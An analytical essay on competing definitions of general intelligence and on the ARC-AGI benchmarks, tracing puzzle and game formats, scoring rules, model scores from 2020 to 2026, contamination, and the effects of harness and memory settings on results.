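On a podcast in December 2025, Yann LeCun said there is "no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, the term means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised, and our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they cannot hold enough continuations in memory.

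The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

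*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-authored, gave a fuller reply two months later. It argues that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, whatever they could learn in principle. This seems right. A laptop that tried every possible program in turn could also learn a great deal, given unlimited time and memory, but nobody would call it intelligent. The point in Hassabis's favour is that people learn so much with so little, which is a claim about efficiency.

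Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise Chollet for writing that human intelligence is "general" only "in a limited sense", which they call a contradiction in terms. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to outperform people at anything important people do, and can also do useful things people can't. But they favour measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's measure. In a later LinkedIn post, which The Decoder covered, LeCun wrote that real intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training.

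LeCun and Chollet agree that people are specialised and that learning matters more than stored skill. They differ over the word "general" and over whether human abilities should be the target. Hassabis defended the concept of general intelligence, but he did not think AI had achieved it. A month after the exchange, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

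### Objections to the measure

Nobody can calculate Chollet's quantity, because no algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every string. The logician Yuri Gurevich points out in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) that no algorithm can even estimate that length to within a fixed error. One can keep finding shorter programs, but there is no general way to know how close the best one found is to the shortest.

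Gurevich also shows that the result depends on the programming language. Switching languages can change every length by a constant. Theorists usually ignore such constants, but they matter here because Chollet's difficulty is a ratio of lengths. Suppose the ratio is 1/100 in one language. In a language where both lengths are a million longer, it becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task goes from nearly trivial to nearly as difficult as possible. One could agree on a single language with as little built-in information as possible, but the scores would still depend on that choice. Gurevich still concludes that the formalism can serve as motivation and that Chollet's approach doesn't really rest on it.

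Legg and Hutter face the same problem, and reply that defining something is different from testing for it. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice they run many statistical tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, a patterned sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random. Chollet similarly writes that a computable approximation could guide research. Because quantifying priors in full is impractical, he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar priors, and seeing which needs less experience to reach the same level of skill.

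This is a good defence of the idea, but it makes the idea depend on the tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, warns that such a test may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet admitted in 2019 that he had not measured the difficulty of his puzzles or established that success on them predicts success at anything else. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2010, raised the underlying question when Gurevich asked him about the definition: "what real world phenomenon does it correspond to?" Chollet claims that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition, so the fair way to judge it is by the research and predictions it leads to.

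Pretraining makes the formula difficult to apply to language models, because the formula assumes that a system starts each task with only its built-in priors. Chollet calls this a simplification and says that the formula could be extended to lifelong learning. What a model absorbed in pretraining is a prior if the "system" is the finished model, but pretraining is experience if the system is the untrained network together with its training algorithm. Whatever the model learned about the task ends up in the denominator either way, but the score can differ a good deal. Treating the knowledge as a prior also reduces the formula's difficulty term, while treating it as experience includes relevant information that the model saw repeatedly before it absorbed any.

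The practical problem is worse, since nobody knows how much of a training set of trillions of tokens is relevant to a given puzzle. The formula gives an exact way to express the disagreement about in-context learning, but not the numbers needed to resolve it.

Evolution also gave people priors, over hundreds of millions of years, but Chollet argues that it could pass on very little information, because DNA could encode only what affected survival and stayed stable over long periods. He adds that people share most of their core knowledge with other primates. Nobody inherits a knowledge of algebra, for example. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) cites as a strength of the definition that it accounts for skills that natural selection built into animals. Under the definition, a spider gets little credit for its intricate web because the skill is mostly inborn.

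This reply works for knowledge about the world, but less well for ways of learning. Chollet excludes innate learning strategies from the priors that a test should control for, because he considers them part of intelligence itself. Yet he admits that the line between such strategies and knowledge is partly subjective, because knowledge also helps people learn. Pretraining may give a language model general ways of learning as well as facts. If so, to be consistent, a test should not control for those ways of learning either, and some of those trillions of tokens would correspond to human evolution rather than to a human lifetime of reading. The comparison between people and language models depends heavily on how large that share is, which is an open question.

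The formula also leaves out computing power. A system that starts with little knowledge and sees few examples can still score highly if it tests a billion candidate programs for every puzzle. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as factors that others could add. He left them out because he thought efficient use of information was the most useful thing to work on in 2019, and he noted that it often reduces energy use and risk as well. This is true of animals, which burn energy and risk harm with every attempt, but less true of reasoning models, which can make up for a lack of examples by computing for longer.

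*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a broader score:

viability × gain in competence / (data + energy + development + time)

Viability is how well the system maintains the conditions for its own survival, which matters for organisms but has no obvious meaning for most software. The denominator adds the cost of development and two of the factors Chollet listed, energy and time, but it has no separate term for computation or risk. One can't add examples to joules and hours without first deciding how many joules an example is worth, and different exchange rates would produce different rankings.

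Finally, capability may matter more than efficiency. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares learning efficiency with five other definitions and prefers one that combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. Chollet accepts skill as the right measure when people only want a system to do the task exactly as specified. He also recommends comparing efficiency only between systems that can reach the same level of skill. That comparison can't rank a fast learner that never gets beyond mediocre against a slow one that eventually surpasses every human, though many buyers would choose the slow one.

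Inefficient learning is also less of a problem for machines because a trained model can be copied. Every surgeon has to train from the beginning, but a company can train a model once and run a million copies. If the same task comes up a million times, it hardly matters that the model needed a thousand times as much practice as a person. Efficiency matters when a task will come up only once, or when it is too new for anyone to have collected the data, as with a disease that appeared last month.

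## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles from few examples

Chollet published his definition in 2019 with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a different rule that the solver must work out from a few examples, so practising on one puzzle should help very little with the next. In early 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. For years language models solved almost none of these puzzles, but the best models now solve nearly all of them.

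### A puzzle step by step

As *ARC Prize 2025* explains, a puzzle gives the solver at least two pairs of grids, and typically three. Each grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. In every pair, a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input and has at most two attempts to produce the output with every cell correct.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, describe a simple puzzle from a related set called ConceptARC. It goes roughly like this:

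1. The first example input shows several coloured shapes at different heights. The output is the same grid with two of the shapes missing.
2. In the other examples, two shapes disappear as well. Comparing the examples, a person notices that the missing shapes are always the highest and the lowest.
3. The new input has another arrangement of shapes. The solver deletes the highest and the lowest and leaves everything else alone.

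People see the grids as pictures, but a language model usually gets them as rows of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour, and this difference matters.

### Puzzle sets and human scores

Chollet published 800 of the 1,000 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and held back the rest. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation provides public puzzles for practice but takes official scores only from two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each, one semi-private and one private. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, and some of those puzzles could leak because they are sent to the companies' servers. It uses the private set to score its yearly competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Competition entries run with limited computing power and no internet access, so nobody outside the foundation should see those puzzles.

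People have solved every private ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and every puzzle in the final ARC-AGI-2 set, but a typical person doesn't solve them all. Two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation gave each puzzle to between two and ten members of the public, and every puzzle in the final set had at least two solvers. Beger and colleagues cite a human average of 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which are somewhat easier than the private ones. For ARC-AGI-2, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) gives a human average of 60%.

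### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The early scores are good evidence that scale alone was not enough. GPT-3 solved none of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2020. In 2024, after a great deal of scaling, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5%.

Chollet and Knoop set up their competition in 2024 to test whether AGI needs new ideas. ARC Prize (2024) reported in December that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest. Scores on a second leaderboard, which allowed large commercial models and a thousand times the computing budget, rose at about the same pace. At that point, a clever method on modest hardware was doing as well as the largest models.

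Later that month the foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on the semi-private puzzles. o3 scored 75.7% on its low setting and 87.5% on its high one. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities", and contrasted it with the limitations of earlier LLMs. But he didn't think o3 was AGI. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

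ARC-AGI-2 briefly restored the gap. The table shows some of the main results on both tests.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
| December 2024 | Competition winner, with test-time training | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, high setting | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% |
| November 2025 | Competition winner (NVARC) | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% |
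| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Competition winner (Fields Model) | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |

The 2026 scores for commercial models come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list. Ten of its entries since June, from three companies, score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The test no longer separates the best models, and the few puzzles they still miss may be ambiguous or faulty.

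The competition results are more impressive in one respect, because the entries had to run offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set a target of 85% on the private puzzles within Kaggle's computing limits. Four teams passed it, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen won, competing for the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian non-profit project. The project's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), adds that Chen's system used open-source AI and beat 3,542 other teams. A year earlier, the winning score was 24%.

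### How systems learned to solve the puzzles

The competition winners of 2024 and 2025 relied on test-time training. When the system gets a new puzzle, it makes extra examples from the ones provided, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, since most rules still hold after such changes. It then briefly trains a pretrained network on these examples before answering. Because the network's parameters change during the test, this method directly addresses the complaint that language models stop learning once they are in use.

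NVIDIA, whose team won in 2025, explains that long reasoning by large models would have exceeded the contest's time limit. The team did that reasoning beforehand, used it to produce synthetic puzzles, and trained a small model on them. During the contest, the model needed only test-time training on each new puzzle.

Commercial models mostly use long chains of reasoning instead. *ARC Prize 2025* compares two versions of Google's Gemini 3 on the same ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The ordinary version solved it with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think, the version built for longer reasoning, used 138,000. The extra tokens let a model test a rule and try another if it fails, but most of them are unnecessary on an easy puzzle.

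Program search makes the same process explicit. A system writes many candidate rules as short programs, runs each one on the example inputs, and uses the results to write better candidates. Jeremy Berman, a 2025 prize winner, had a language model write the rules in plain English. Another winner, Eric Pang, used Python and had the system build a library of useful pieces as it went.

The foundation calls these methods refinement loops, because each repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback. Developers can also build such a loop around a finished commercial model. The start-up Poetiq built one for Gemini 3 Pro that raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, although the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. The Decoder reported that by late December 2025 Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for less than $8 per puzzle.

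Refinement works well on these puzzles because a computer can immediately reject any rule that fails to reproduce the example outputs. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that reasoning systems can reliably automate a field if it offers this kind of feedback and if pretraining covered enough of the relevant knowledge. Many real problems, such as choosing a business strategy, can't be checked quickly against examples with known answers.

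### New ideas or more scale

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 fit Chollet and Knoop's 2024 claim that more scale would not be enough. Four years of scaling raised scores by five percentage points, and then test-time training and reasoning raised them by about eighty more within months.

A recent comparison of open models also suggests that size matters less than how a model is designed and trained. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on new puzzles in the ARC format. The older Qwen3, with 32 billion parameters, got 10.5% of the answers right, while the newer Qwen3.5, with 27 billion, got 63.5%. Both are reasoning models, so the improvement must come from better training, better data or changes in design.

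But OpenAI, one of the companies that bet on scale, had the missing method working six months after Chollet and Knoop launched the prize, and presumably started on it well before. Once the method existed, scale helped again. In Mondorf and colleagues' tests, the larger model in every family did better than the smaller one, often by a factor of about two. The foundation's list shows a similar pattern for Anthropic's models from autumn 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, the small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3%, the middle-sized Sonnet 5.5 83.9% and the large Opus 5.5 93.3%.

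The critics were right that bigger pretraining runs would not solve these puzzles, but any who concluded that the large companies were pursuing a dead end were wrong. Chollet could call o3 a break with earlier LLMs and so keep his claim about LLMs. That describes the technical change fairly, but it makes the claim much less useful for forecasting. In mid-2024, anyone trying to predict how AI would do on ARC-AGI-1 by Christmas would have been badly misled by "LLMs can't do this".

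AI systems also closed the gap faster on ARC-AGI-2. They took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, but a commercial model reached 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 no more than fifteen months after the benchmark's first competition opened.

In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that the remaining gap in accuracy was mostly a matter of engineering, but that the gap in efficiency still required "science and ideas". The part about accuracy held up well. Efficiency is harder to judge because it can mean either low computing cost or, as in Chollet's formula, learning from little information. The 2026 winner did well on computing cost, reaching 91.25% within the contest's limits. Its score doesn't show how efficiently it learned, because it built on open-source AI and nobody has measured how much of what that AI had already learned was relevant to the puzzles.

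### Contamination and dependence on knowledge

Hidden test puzzles stop a model from memorising the answers, but a model can still benefit from training on very similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* gives evidence that this happened. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, matching ARC's colour code. That code is arbitrary, so the model almost certainly learned it from ARC material in its training data.

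The foundation could not tell whether Google had included this material deliberately, or how much it helped. Knowing that 3 is green doesn't solve a puzzle, but a model that has trained on hundreds of public puzzles and years of online discussion about them probably has a good idea of the kinds of rules puzzle designers like. Developers can also make their own practice material, as NVIDIA's team did. The format was new to everyone in 2019, but by 2026 it was one of the most familiar in AI. A high score is therefore now weaker evidence of developer-aware generalisation, which is what Chollet wanted to measure.

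*ARC Prize 2025* concludes more broadly that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject in a way that human reasoning does not. The contrast seems overstated. People also reason much better about subjects they know, and often struggle to follow an argument about an unfamiliar area of law, for example. AI may well depend on such knowledge much more than people do, but the colour code is only weak evidence of that.

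### Right answers from the wrong rules

Models may also find the right output without grasping the idea behind the puzzle. ConceptARC makes this easier to investigate because each puzzle focuses on one simple concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". It covers 16 concepts, with 30 test items for each. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which introduced the set, reported that people did far better on it than any machine tested.

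Beger and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, gave all 480 items to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They varied whether the model saw digits or images, and whether it could write and run Python code. Each model had to state its rule in words as well as produce the output grid. The researchers then sorted the rules into those that used the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples.

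On the puzzle about the highest and lowest shapes, for example, Claude found the intended rule. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and deleted the first two. This fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the new input. The rule from o3 was to delete all the smallest shapes, which didn't fit the examples. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead took the colours that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-lowest digit, which happened to give the right answer.

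The results below are for models that could run code. In the last column, the models worked from digits and people worked from images, the only format people were shown.

| Solver | Correct, from digits | Correct, from images | Intended rule, from images | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | about 27% |
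| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not comparable | about 7% |

When the grids were given as digits, o3 slightly outscored people, but over a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule that didn't capture the intended idea. When the grids were given as images, the models often stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid, partly because they misjudged its size. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone can overstate a model's grasp of the ideas with digits and understate it with images.

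The comparison with people is less certain than the percentages make it look. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those rules had missed the intended idea, the human figure would rise from 7% to about 26%, nearly the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, but the true gap could still be much smaller than 20 points. Also, only someone looking at digits could make the mistake of sorting by colour digit, and nobody has tested people that way. Beger and colleagues accept this, but say that how people would do with digits doesn't matter for their argument, because they were responding to others who had taken high scores on digits as proof of humanlike abstraction.

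A stated rule might not reflect how a model actually reached its answer, but the rule and the grid agreed in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. The rules varied between attempts. When the researchers ran a subset of 48 items three times, a model's rule fell into the same group every time for only about 55% of the items. All three models date from the first half of 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about GPT-6.2.

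In a November 2026 study, Mondorf and colleagues tested for shortcuts in a different way. They wrote a program to generate 1,600 new ConceptARC-style puzzles, each with ten test inputs instead of the usual few. A model that has found the rule should solve all ten. Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, the best of the eight open models, solved at least one input on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%.

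Careless slips would produce some of this drop even in a solver that understood every rule. If it made a mistake on 3% of inputs, it would get all ten right on only 74% of puzzles. Slips alone can't explain the 23%, however. If this model's errors had fallen at random, it would have got all ten right on about 1% of puzzles, so it seems to have mastered some rules and only partly grasped many others. It did well on spatial ideas such as "centre" (83%) and badly on counting (33%) and on "same and different" (36%). The study left out the leading commercial models, which might do much better.

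Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal states after the models had read a puzzle's examples. These states tended to be more similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when the grids looked quite different. In 73% of comparisons, a puzzle's state was closer to that of a random puzzle with the same operation than to that of a random puzzle with a different one, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore seem to represent operations such as "move" or "recolour" in a general way, although the study didn't establish that they use these representations to find their answers.

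### What small systems can do

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 as many as GPT-3. It trained only on ARC data, and training and answering together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. It scored about 76% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, almost the same as o3 on its low setting, though o3 was tested on a different set of puzzles.

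Other researchers have built even smaller models. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) treated the grids as pictures and reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with an image model that also trained only on ARC data. CompressARC, one of the prize-winning projects of 2025, has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. For each puzzle, it starts from random parameters and searches for the most compact description of the examples. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

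These results support Chollet's view that scale isn't the only route to solving such puzzles. But they are also a problem for his test, because a system can evidently do well on ARC-AGI-1 without being general. Cognizant's model can't hold a conversation or add up a bill, yet it matches a score that Chollet called a breakthrough when o3 achieved it. The o3 score was remarkable because the same model could also write code and answer questions about chemistry, which ARC scores don't show.

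ARC-AGI-2 is harder for small systems. Cognizant's model scored about 17% on it, or 22% with eight copies combined. Faisal mentions a similarly sized model (76 million parameters) that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. Large models lead by about 60 points, which suggests that broad pretraining still helps a lot on the harder puzzles, through general knowledge, exposure to ARC material, or both.

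*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Nicky Case and Nora Danger, describes their program AlexNot, which has no neural network. AlexNot searches for the short program that best compresses a puzzle's examples, guided by hand-written detectors for things like objects and symmetries. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, less than 1/5,000 of the 2025 winner's cost. Combined with that winner, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so the two approaches evidently solve partly different puzzles. By Chollet's accounting, some of the credit for AlexNot's score belongs to its developers, who built in the detectors.

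Mondorf and colleagues also trained an 18-million-parameter version of Hu and colleagues' image model on their own new puzzles. With the usual three examples per puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test inputs right. Retrained with 24 examples per puzzle, it got 77.4%, more than any of the language models had managed with three. A tiny network could therefore learn most of these rules with enough examples, but the language models, with their extensive pretraining, needed far fewer examples to reach most of that accuracy.

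## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, requires the solver to collect its own evidence by acting, whereas the two earlier tests provide examples. It consists of 135 small video games, all made by human designers, and the player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The prompt in the foundation's launch report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), contains only a statement that the model is playing a game, an instruction to try to win, and directions for sending moves.

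The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

In the game code-named cd82, for example, one key turns a container, another dips it in paint, and the top-left corner shows a pattern. The player has to discover what the keys do, guess that the pattern is the target, and work out which way to turn the container before each dip. Eight of the eleven people who tried the game finished it.

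The foundation wanted to test four abilities:

- Exploration means finding things out by acting, since the game offers no information otherwise.
- Modelling means turning observations into a theory of the game that predicts what a move will do.
- Goal-setting means working out what would count as winning.
- Planning and execution means finding a series of moves that gets there, and changing course when something unexpected happens.

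The games assume only the core knowledge that Chollet described in 2019, so they contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers considered two games probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 semi-private ones to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition.

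### Scoring and the human baseline

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. Thinking is free, because only actions that affect the game count. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human to AI actions penalises systems that try things blindly until something works. A game's score is the average of its level scores weighted by level number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. In a five-level game, a player that completes all but the last level can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final result is the average over all games.

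Accounts of the test define "human actions" differently because the foundation changed the rule soon after the launch. At first it used the second-best of ten first-time players and capped each level's score at 100%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the foundation switched to the median player and raised the cap to 115% on 14 April. The median includes only players who completed the level, and if their number is even, the foundation uses the slower of the middle two. A version of the launch report dated 20 April still has the old rule in its formula but the new one in its chapter on human performance.

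ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the lowest possible number of moves. The old cap also kept a player who was far ahead on every other level from making up for one poor result. The foundation put the effect at about half a percentage point, but it can be much larger for a model that needs about as many moves as an ordinary person. If the second-best person needs 20 moves and the median person needs 30, a model that needs 30 would have scored 44% under the old rule and scores 100% under the new one.

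Even the median is a fairly demanding standard, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. In the foundation's table for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI later estimated from the same records that the average human tester would score 48%. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one, usually out of about ten. It revised or dropped games that didn't meet this condition.

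The pseudonymous forum writer momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the contrast between "100%" for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measures to get a striking result. The complaint is fair for the 100%, which is true by construction, but the scoring rule can't explain why models did so badly. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times as many moves as people needed, so any level it completed was worth at least about 4%. A slow model that finished everything would have scored ten times the best model's score at launch. In a six-level game the first level counts for 1/21 of the score, so the launch record of 0.37% is about what a model would get by clearing only the first level of one game out of thirteen.

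### Scores from March to November 2026

The foundation now reports results for two kinds of harness. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, the model also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves, using memory features that its developer built. The table shows scores on the semi-private games.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
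| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | – |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | – |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | – |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
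| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Astra's score of 99.9% was widely shared alongside Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores come from different harnesses, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. On the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase in eight weeks. The article's headline overstates the harness's role, because the harness accounts for the last 37 points of Astra's score but most of the improvement over Sol came from the model.

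Doing well on the older puzzles did not guarantee doing well on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a model Thinking Machines released in November, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Working out a rule from given examples and finding one by experiment seem to be different abilities, at least in smaller models.

### Why the early models failed

In May the foundation examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote down the right strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare it with the models' recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. Three kinds of failure kept coming up:

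- A model noticed what a key did but could not fit it into a theory of the game. In cd82, Opus knew by its fourth move that one key turned the container and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never connected this with the target pattern.
- A model mistook the game for one it knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game called ls20 as if it were Breakout, and in other runs the models looked for the rules of Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban.
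- A model cleared a level without understanding how. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus held on to its theory about clicking and never recovered.

Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often found the right idea but failed to commit to it. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

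This looks very much like what Chollet and Knoop had been saying since 2024, that LLMs apply patterns from their training data and do not learn the task in front of them. The models' confusion of these games with known ones is especially good evidence for this view. But the models may also have had trouble seeing the games and keeping track of what they had done.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that models can read the grids well enough, so perception wasn't the obstacle. Its evidence comes from a harness built at Duke University, which let a model write Python code to search and process its record of past moves. On a version of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but on bp35 it scored 0% both ways. The foundation also concludes that gains from a hand-built harness on familiar games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

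Neither conclusion quite follows. A model that can run code can use it to read the grid, so its success doesn't show that it could read the grid unaided. The foundation says that the researchers developed their harnesses on three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and had no access to the rest. By that account, tr87 and bp35 were equally unfamiliar, yet the harness worked on only one of them. People also find bp35 hard. Only one in seven human players finished it, while half finished tr87. The example does show that the result for a single game can depend strongly on the harness.

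Two later studies give perception a larger role. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text-based discovery games, includes an experiment that imitates five public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of characters in place of grids. People use fewer moves than AI systems in the originals, but they lost that advantage in the text versions. The experiment covered only five games, and text can only roughly imitate the puzzles that are spatial by nature. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues for the same view. If this is right, some of the gap in March arose because people saw the games while programs read rows of numbers, and that part had little to do with learning.

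### What a model remembers between moves

The evidence on memory is stronger. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and the short notes it had sent with them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

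The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record can hold about 42 frames. Many games take far longer, and some of Astra's notes come from after frame 700 of a single game. A player could therefore lose its record of the early experiments in which it had learned what the keys did.

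OpenAI reran Sol with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises older material when the record gets too long, whereas the official harness deletes it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one-sixth as much text. The model was the same in both runs, so the first score greatly understated its ability. But 38.3% is still below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for an average person, so memory was only part of the problem.

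This also makes the replay analysis harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 often named the right idea and then started over, as one would expect from a player that forgot its reasoning after each move. Opus's confident mistakes are harder to explain this way.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if they were not made for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. In March the foundation had said that official scores would use no harness, reasoning that a future AGI would not need task-specific help.

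That article's headline comparison is questionable because Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the semi-private games and Sol's 38.3% from the public ones. ARC Prize has also contradicted itself on which set is harder, describing the public games as easier in its launch report but as harder in its current testing policy.

### Astra's result in detail

The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. Each cost is for a full run of the 55 semi-private games and is rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

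| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

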